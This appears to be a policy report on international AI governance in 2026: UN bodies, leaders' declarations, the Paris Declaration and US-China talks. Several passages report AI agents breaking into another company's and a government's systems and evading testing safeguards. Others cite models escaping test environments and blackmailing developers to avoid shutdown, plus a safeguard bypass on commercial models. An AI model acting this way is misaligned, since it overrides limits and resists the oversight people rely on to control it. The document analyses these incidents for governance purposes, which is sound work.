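
The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 member states voted in favour, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank.

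Two Americans and two Chinese researchers nevertheless sit on the Panel. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. Britain urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. This was good advice because one of the co-chairs is a prominent campaigner.

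### What the Panel has reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in time for the first Dialogue in July. It found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed thresholds the developers set themselves, but that they define these thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification". Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

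This will not surprise anyone who has compared the companies' safety frameworks, but a delegate who wants to raise the problem can now cite forty scientists appointed by the General Assembly instead of having to rely on an American or European non-profit. The members affirmed that they broadly agree with the report, though none has to endorse every point.

The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make big decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This is close to an argument for precautionary limits, but the Panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

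The Panel listed an upcoming EU requirement for providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, and public incident databases that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain. It compared these databases with established safety practices in other high-risk industries but did not design a common reporting system.

The Panel's second publication, a brief on AI agents released on 21 September, was more pointed. It was prompted by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Panel defined loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The Panel found that a real system had met all three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended,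 the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it.

The UN's page for the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is probably the Panel's most useful finding for diplomats, because it gives even the United States a selfish reason to exchange incident reports. The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It presents approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, not recommendations.

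*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. The criticism is fair about emphasis. The Panel acknowledged that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and called this the immediate lesson, but it reserved its strongest language for training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The two diagnoses suggest different rules. If poor containment was the main cause, regulators could set standards for test environments fairly soon. But if the training methods are at fault, better containment would only delay the problem, and governments may eventually need to limit what developers build.

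The brief also depended on what others had disclosed. The Panel used statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. The Panel has no power to demand logs or question employees, so if both companies had said nothing, it would have had very little to assess.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers among over 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The programme's four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps between countries, safety, and human rights.

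One session of just under three hours covered both safety and how different countries' rules can work together. The UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, records the most concrete proposal. Costa Rica's representative, who co-chaired the session, suggested that before the 2027 Dialogue governments work on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation and incident reports that other countries can use. They could later recognise one another's tests and audits while keeping their own laws.

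Matching one set of AI rules to another is difficult. A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, said its staff had tried to do it with AI, but a simple match failed on the word "transparency". An international standard uses the word to mean that a model can be explained, while the EU's AI Act requires a company to supply evidence such as system logs. A Japanese government adviser was more optimistic. His team had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with the Southeast Asian countries' framework and found many more similarities than gaps. But both texts are voluntary, and governments tend to interpret definitions more strictly when fines depend on them.

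Some leaders went further than the session did. G20 Interfaith's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that several, including Ireland's president, warned about recursive self-improvement and argued that only the UN has the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

The co-chairs' list of agreed themes reflects little of this urgency. Their summary, excerpted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. The second is that wide gaps in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist and need investment. The third is that governments and others must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that nobody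 can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring people together.

None of the four areas mentions red lines, capability thresholds or incident reporting. The first even endorses weighing benefits against risks, which a red line is supposed to rule out. Civil society groups had asked for the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The co-chairs evidently did not think governments were converging on that list.

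### How a place on the agenda could become a rule

Discussions at the UN follow a procedure that can help a government advance a proposal. Suppose Costa Rica wants every government to warn another when an AI agent breaks into computers on its territory. Without the two UN bodies, its diplomats would have to convince other governments one by one that the problem is real, agree on terms with each, and find an occasion to discuss a text.

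Now they can start from the Panel's brief, which describes such an incident and defines loss of control. In early 2027 they send the Dialogue's co-chairs one sentence: "A state that learns of such a break-in should notify the affected state within 72 hours." Delegates argue over it and change "should" to "is encouraged to" and "within 72 hours" to "promptly". The weakened sentence enters the common understandings, and later that year the General Assembly repeats it in a resolution.

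The sentence is still not binding, but a legislature drafting its own reporting law could borrow the definition and restore the 72-hour deadline. A government that learned of a break-in from the newspapers could complain that the other state had ignored a text it had accepted. Because the Dialogue is meant to meet every year, someone could raise the complaint there in front of the other delegations.

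One determined government could block a notification rule at the consultation stage, since diplomats usually seek consensus when a resolution asks them to "agree". The General Assembly could vote instead, and the 117–2 result suggests supporters might well win. But a rule that the United States rejected would miss many of the companies whose agents are most likely to cause the incidents.

Costa Rica could also seek a more ambitious outcome. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the Dialogue produce a roadmap. One annex would set out a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. The resolution doesn't require such a document, but nothing in it prevents the 2027 co-chairs from proposing one.

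### The climate precedent

People who hope for more from the Panel often think of climate change. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, completed its first report in August 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that December, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, 21 months after the report. On the same schedule, counting from July 2026, governments would adopt an AI treaty in April 2028.

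The IPCC's report gave negotiators a common starting point, though it was not the only cause of the convention. The United States ratified the convention within months. There are several reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same path.

In 1988 the General Assembly asked the climate panel, the IPCC, for elements that a future convention might include, and the panel's working group on responses supplied some. The Scientific Panel on AI has no such request, and its mandate makes it hard to offer them unasked. Governments also belong to the IPCC and approve its summaries line by line. That process is slow and tends to soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. The AI Panel could publish a brief two months after the break-in because its findings need no approval from the UN, but this also means that no government has to stand by them.

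AI is also harder for outsiders to measure. Scientists anywhere can measure carbon dioxide in the air and estimate a country's emissions from its use of coal, oil and gas, but they can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. AI changes faster, too. The Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, which is less time than the climate negotiators took.

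In one respect, an international agreement should be easier to reach on AI than on climate change. Almost every country burns fossil fuels, whereas the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Panel. An agreement among a handful of states could therefore cover most frontier development. But it would cover much less if either the United States or China stayed out, and the United States has so far opposed even the Panel.

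The 1992 climate convention was also a modest achievement. It set an objective and a schedule of meetings, but no binding cuts in emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified. An AI treaty on the same model would probably contain a statement of purpose, a reporting duty and an annual conference, but no red lines.

### The Security Council meeting

Unlike the two new bodies, the Security Council deals with military matters and can impose obligations on all UN members. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

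Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the meeting. Bengio spoke much more freely in person than the Panel does in its reports, telling ambassadors that companies were choosing to race one another and could slow down. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each speaker wanted.

| Speaker | Limits and standards | Incidents |
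|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Panel | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No system without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and keep it safe; common standards for measuring capabilities | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats |
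| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; common tests, and ways for states to verify commitments | Notification of incidents that affect global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for monitoring; wider use of open-source AI | Mandatory sharing of full records of what an agent did |

All four asked for some form of incident reporting, so it looks like the easiest measure to agree on. Delangue asked for the most demanding version and had the best reason to, since OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. He was also the most sceptical of frightening language about AI, so support for incident reporting doesn't depend on expecting a catastrophe.

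The proposals for limits need more work. Altman's condition would achieve little as a red line if each company decided for itself what counts as strong evidence. Amodei's ban would be easy for states to sign because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to develop such weapons by any means. It would add something only if governments also required developers to stop their models from helping private individuals make them, and checked that they did. His proposal on verification is therefore more important than the ban.

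The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American delegate had argued in February that AI will shape economic and strategic competition for the rest of the century, and that the UN should concentrate on its core missions instead of trying to regulate it. This position has some merit, because most governments in the General Assembly have no frontier developers and would bear little of the direct cost of a strict rule. A rival of the United States might also sign the rule and ignore it.

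But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anyone, and a treaty would bind the United States only if it chose to join. The delegate's own list of core missions also began with international peace and security. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. When an American company's software gets into another government's records, that government can reasonably call it an international matter. Spain's representative had said more generally in February that AI demands frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

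For now, the UN Security Council won't impose a binding red line that the United States or China opposes, because either country can veto it.

### Türk's red lines and Guterres's framework

Two senior UN officials have asked for more than the new bodies can. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council. He said AI is "too powerful" if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

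Türk was right to address the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains. The Panel's report names firms that each hold at least 80% of the world market for a step in making advanced chips, including ASML in Europe and TSMC in East Asia. A red line enforced only by the home governments of these firms and of the AI developers could reach almost every frontier developer, without needing all 193 UN member states to sign.

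His examples would be difficult to turn into law. Researchers at more than one company have already observed blackmail in tests, so a literal ban might cover models that people use today. Whether a model escapes also depends on how well its developer built the test environment, so a model that escapes could be much less dangerous than one that doesn't. Regulators would have to specify the environment along with the behaviour.

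Guterres has asked for something broader and less strict. The day after he appealed in Barbados for a framework within a year, he told the Security Council that he wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) adds that he wanted credible, independent oversight and accountability for companies.

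A framework for managing risks might contain prohibitions, but governments could instead fill it with duties to publish and assess, as California did. The independent oversight is the ambitious part, because no international body oversees AI companies today. Guterres made a separate and firmer demand that humans alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Does development crowd out safety?

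Critics complain that the UN process spends its limited time on access to AI and too little on restrictions. The resolution partly supports them. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, and safe AI is one of seven subjects listed under that purpose. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China had asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". None of the four initiatives Guterres announced in Geneva would limit what a frontier developer may build. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, a global fund and an environmental transparency scheme.

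Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, make a different version of the complaint. They object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good, which they say hides the question of who profits. They also found military use and domestic surveillance largely missing from the discussions. They think researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms thoroughly, so the Dialogue should move on to mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines.

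Developing countries have a strong reply, which is that the capacity to test models is also the capacity to verify an agreement. A government without engineers can't tell whether anyone has crossed a red line it agreed to. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it cited a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Investing in testing would also help with a more immediate danger, which is that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

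This reply is convincing for testing laboratories and trained regulators, but much less so for data centres and subsidised access to chatbots. A delegate could gauge the 2027 Dialogue's commitment to safety by asking how much of the capacity-building funding goes to evaluation.

There is also a political argument for the broad agenda. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, stressed during the negotiations that its flexibility did not mean giving up on capacity-building. A forum devoted only to catastrophic risk would probably have attracted far fewer than 163 delegations. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later meeting where some participants thought the Panel's report had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety and security, while others found the report abstract.

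### The five questions

| Question | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | No government or company | No government or company |
| What must they do? | Members must publish a yearly report; governments needn't respond | Co-chairs must write a summary and, in 2027, consult governments on common understandings |
| Who can check? | The Panel can assess companies only from research and what they or others disclose | Nobody, and governments have made no commitments there to check |
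| What follows a breach? | At most, a critical finding in a report | At most, criticism from other delegations |
| How easily can a party withdraw? | A government can ignore the findings at any time | A government can stay away or send a junior official |

The United States has come close to that last option. Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent from Geneva, but Tanner and colleagues record that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, gave a speech there about AI adoption and economic growth. Sending an adviser let the United States state its position without giving the event much weight.

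There is little sign so far that the Panel or the Dialogue has changed how any developer or government acts, so neither yet meets the definition of an intermediate outcome. The Panel is closer because a legislature could use its findings immediately, without anyone else's consent.

### What governments will decide in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The co-chairs, who are in charge of the common understandings, are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. South Korea helped to announce the Seoul commitments and already regulates frontier developers under a law that includes a computing threshold.

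Those understandings then feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. The review is scheduled for the session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the resolution names venues for only the first two Dialogues. A government that wants to end the Dialogue may not need to win a vote against it if the others can't agree on how to renew it.

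Guterres will no longer be in office to argue for it, and his successor, who takes over on 1 January 2027, may have other priorities. Guterres gave governments a year to produce a risk-management framework. That deadline falls in November 2027, during the same Assembly session as the review, so the new Secretary-General could ask the Assembly to consider both together.

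## What have the 2026 leaders' declarations committed anyone to?

A group of national leaders can agree on a page of text within weeks, without waiting for the UN, and in the autumn of 2026 this happened twice. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control on 21 September, and governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November. Neither is legally binding. In the Call for Control, the leaders mostly ask other people to act, but the Paris Declaration contains a few promises specific enough for outsiders to hold the signatories to.

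### What the Call for Control asks for

According to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders were responding to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders make requests of companies, governments and UN members.

The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, because a company can drop a requirement it sets for itself and can't impose one on its competitors. Governments can make testing mandatory, but the leaders who signed didn't commit theirs to doing so. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) correctly reported that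 the leaders had urged "binding safety measures", but they didn't adopt any.

Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already makes developers evaluate the most powerful models, so this request adds little to existing law there. In a country without such a law, a leader who meant it would have to introduce a bill.

The signatories ask governments, including their own, to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The 20 countries could start exchanging incident reports among themselves without anyone else's permission. But the leaders didn't define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or name an office to receive the reports.

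In their most ambitious proposal, which is also the most weakly worded, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A government could meet this request by sending a representative to a workshop.

### Evian and New Delhi

Two earlier meetings in 2026 contributed less. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with the leaders. Tanner and colleagues record that the AI discussions covered incident sharing, supply chains and infrastructure, but the AI commitments they list from the leaders' nine declarations concern children's safety. The leaders' texts didn't mention the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, the G7's own scheme for AI developers, although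 the G7 had updated the framework a month before.

The Paris signatories name Evian as one of five efforts that they say laid the groundwork for their declaration. They don't name the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, and the Call for Control doesn't mention it either. The summit may still have mattered for other reasons.

### What the Paris signatories promised

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is much longer than the Call, and its wording varies widely in strength. Sorting the text by verb gives the following result.

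| Strength | What the signatories wrote |
|---|---|
| Promised by everyone | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository; comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and build early warning systems |
| Promised by developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation "where appropriate"; have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use; work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight |
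| Promised by governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Only "recognised" or "acknowledged" | The need for clear legal liability when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders; the risk that people strip the safeguards from open models; the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time; the value of better incident reporting |
| Only to be explored | Whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help, and what it would cover |

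The promise about shutdown is the most concrete. It covers training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves out, and a company that signed can't easily deny later that it agreed to have a shutdown mechanism. But the signatories don't specify when a developer must use the mechanism, who decides, or how fast a model must stop. Their examples include "restrictions" and "pauses" as well as shutdowns, so a company might argue that slowing a model down is enough. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control. Once a developer such as Mistral AI has published a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies that other people run.

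The signatories hedge their commitment to independent evaluation more heavily. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to keep evaluators out could probably continue to do so without violating the commitment.

The promise of "strict compliance" with national standards commits signatories only to whatever standards their national authority has set. It demands little of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the best-known signatories, because they are American and the US scheme is voluntary. The order President Trump signed in June lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and Tanner and colleagues point out that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

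All the signatories say they are committed to reporting and early warning systems, but a few lines later they only "recognize the value" of strengthening the existing arrangements, and they name no incident that anyone must report. They also want to share "precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase worth keeping because it would include worrying signs that appear before anyone is hurt. In California and New York, a bad test result alone doesn't trigger a company's duty to report, and a government that took this phrase seriously could close that gap.

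The whistleblower promise is the clearest one governments made on their own behalf, and it is easy to check. In a year, a campaigner could ask all nine governments where an employee with concerns should report them.

The text was still changing on the day of the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says the discussions showed an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency posted that evening, adds "verification" to the list, as does the Dutch copy. However, the word appears only in the summary of the discussions, and none of the signatories promised to allow verification.

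### Who signed and who stayed away

The number of signatories to the Call for Control depends on the date. The call launched with 22 signatures from 20 countries and the Commission, because both the president and prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. By 24 September, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines were referring to more than 27 heads of state and government.

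Canada's 9 November list for Paris has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch list from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It leaves out the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 10 November |
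|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
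| Missing governments | United States, China, India, Japan, France, United Kingdom | United States, China, India, Germany; also the European Commission |
| Missing developers | Not applicable | Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and every Chinese developer |

Only two of the 20 countries on the September list, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, are home to any of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments. For most of the others, calling for tighter control of frontier developers put almost no burden on their own industry. France, which is home to one of the Seoul companies, Mistral AI, did not join, and the trade publication Le Monde Informatique mentioned its absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted a declaration that cites the Call as groundwork.

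The Paris list is better in this respect because the companies signed for themselves. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But 15 of the 20 countries from September did not sign, and neither did the European Commission, which has stronger powers over frontier developers than any of the nine governments that did.

### What an outsider could check

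Brundage (2026) concluded in a paper on auditing frontier AI that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit.

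The emphasis on process makes sense because nobody can yet examine a trained model and confirm that it will never help anyone build a weapon. But an auditor can find out whether the company tested the model for this risk before release, who read the results, and whether that person had the authority to stop the release. Passing such an audit would show that the company had done what it said it would do, though not that the model was safe.

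Some of the Paris promises would be much easier to audit than others, and shutdown is probably the easiest. An auditor could arrive unannounced, ask the developer to halt a training run, and time how long it takes for every machine to stop. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so the interruption would cost some money but wouldn't ruin the model. A good auditor would also test a harder case, in which an AI agent has already started jobs on other computers, because stopping the main program might leave those jobs running.

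Anyone can see whether a company has published its evaluation findings, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out the worst ones by calling them sensitive. To check that, an auditor would need the company's internal record of every test it ran and permission to compare that record with the published findings.

Incident reporting is the hardest, because an unreported incident leaves little for an outsider to find. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was another company with its own records and reasons to disclose the attack. If an agent escapes its test environment but stays within its developer's network, the only witnesses work for the developer. Confidential channels for whistleblowers and activity logs that the developer can't edit would help.

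Governments could check some things without relying much on the company. The largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so officials could compare the chips in a data centre with the training runs its owner has declared. This would work less well for smaller runs or for a finished model that a company uses internally.

All of this requires someone to give the auditor access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could agree to that by contract now, whatever the American government thinks of the declaration, but they haven't promised to.

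### How the proposed institution might work

The Call's signatories want an institution that brings governments together when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't say who would decide whether a model has crossed one.

The developer would be the first to know that its model might have crossed a red line and could alert others within hours, but it would also have the strongest reason to conclude that the model fell just short. A national safety institute would be more independent, but it might hesitate to tell foreign governments about a dangerous ability in one of its own country's products. Governments could vote on whether the model had crossed the line, much as the 35 governments on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency decide whether a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. Their decision would have authority, but they would need time, and some would bargain.

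The World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency might suit AI better. The director-general makes the declaration after hearing from a committee of experts, but this isn't always quick. In January 2020 the committee split over COVID-19 at its first meeting, and the declaration came a week later. In AI, a week's delay could push a meeting past the release it was meant to precede.

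Suppose the institution exists and has adopted a single threshold, for models that give people with only a basic biology degree substantial help in producing a known pathogen. On a Monday, Canada's safety institute finds that a Canadian company's unreleased model does this. The international body asks a second laboratory to repeat the test with the same instructions and tools, because small differences in method can change whether a model crosses the threshold. On Friday, the second laboratory gets the same result. The expert committee declares the threshold crossed, and governments meet the following week.

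At that meeting, they could warn companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more carefully, and agree on the safeguards the model must have before anyone sells it in their countries. They could also ask which other developers are close behind, since a second company may reach the same level within months. None of this would require the institution to have power over the developer, but only Canada could stop the release, and only if it had a law that allowed this.

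The meeting would be much less useful if the company were Californian, because the government with the most power to act might not attend. The same is true if the company had already published the weights, because thousands of people would have downloaded the model by then.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) goes further and recommends a treaty that would require audits for any development above a set amount of computing power. The audits would cover the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Everyone can know before training starts whether a model will cross a computing threshold, so there is less to argue about. But governments would have to let an international body halt their own companies' work. The Call's leaders want to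 explore an institution that would convene states, set standards and enable verification, but they didn't ask for it to have that power.

### Starting without Washington and Beijing

The obvious objection to both texts is that the United States and China, the governments that matter most, signed neither. The two countries hold most of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. Stanciuc reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, so the American government was at least listening.

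Events in June showed how much a home government can do. According to War on the Rocks, which covers defence and foreign policy, researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way past the safeguards on two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive told Bessent. Within about a day, the US government had effectively banned both models worldwide. Anthropic said the letter ordering this gave no specific details of the security concern. The signatories of the Call for Control couldn't together have stopped those models so quickly. But it was a poor way to decide, because other countries whose citizens used the models had no say and saw no evidence. An institution with agreed rules of evidence would be slower but much easier to trust.

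There is still a good case for starting with the willing governments. They can protect their own markets without an American signature, and they are already suffering some of the harm. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call two days before disclosing that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. The Netherlands signed both texts and is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. In principle, the Dutch government could insist on safety conditions for the data centres where those chips end up. Nothing in either text suggests this, and using ASML against an ally's companies would be a drastic step.

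Britain has a more realistic opportunity to bind Google, one of the most important developers that didn't sign the Paris Declaration. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the declaration's promises would apply to it if the British government wrote them into law.

However, the willing governments are not a bloc. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, three months before the three countries and the Commission signed the Call. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement had 29 signatories by the summer. A middle-sized country can belong to several of these groups, but it will hesitate to upset a power that leads one of them.

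Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also favours starting with a smaller group and leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase. But the United States leads that group, so the plan supports going ahead without China for a while and gives little support for going ahead without the United States.

Whether a partial group is enough seems to depend on the commitment. Nine governments that share incident reports are better informed even if nobody else joins, and a good test is useful to whoever adopts it. But a limit on capabilities would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic and not their competitors Google, Meta and xAI, and Anthropic has already cited that problem as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual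 restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If that is right, the two countries' absence need not be permanent. But the argument depends on both countries restraining themselves together, and the willing governments can't do that for them.

### The five questions

| Question | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; leaders from 20 countries and the Commission endorsed it at launch | Nine governments and nine companies, by reputation only |
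| What must they do? | Nothing specific; they ask companies to test, governments to coordinate and UN members to explore an institution | Build a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive findings; developers must also disclose known risks and be able to shut models down |
| Who can check? | Anyone can see whether a signatory passes a testing law | Nobody has a right to inspect; developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate |
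| What follows a breach? | At most, some embarrassment | Bad publicity; a company that lied about its safeguards might also break California's law |
| How easily can a party withdraw? | A new leader can simply ignore it | Very easily; Sakana AI was on the first day's list and missing from the next |

The Paris Declaration is closer to an intermediate outcome, since a developer that built a shutdown mechanism because of it would have changed its conduct. The Call would qualify if a signatory made testing compulsory to honour it.

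### After Paris

The Paris signatories set no deadline for the common framework or the public repository, and didn't say who would run either. European leaders had a chance to take up these gaps in mid-November. President Macron's agenda, shown alongside the Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026), listed an informal European Council meeting in Dublin devoted to AI.

The most promising follow-up comes from Britain, whose prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the British government intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. Britain would have to find wording that more governments could accept, but the G20 includes both the United States and China.

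## What have the United States and China agreed between themselves?

The United States and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration, but at a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither measure limits what anyone may build. The two countries came closest to a shared red line in November 2024, when their presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

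### Two texts from one summit

The dialogue goes back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when the two leaders agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats there.

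After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
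| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
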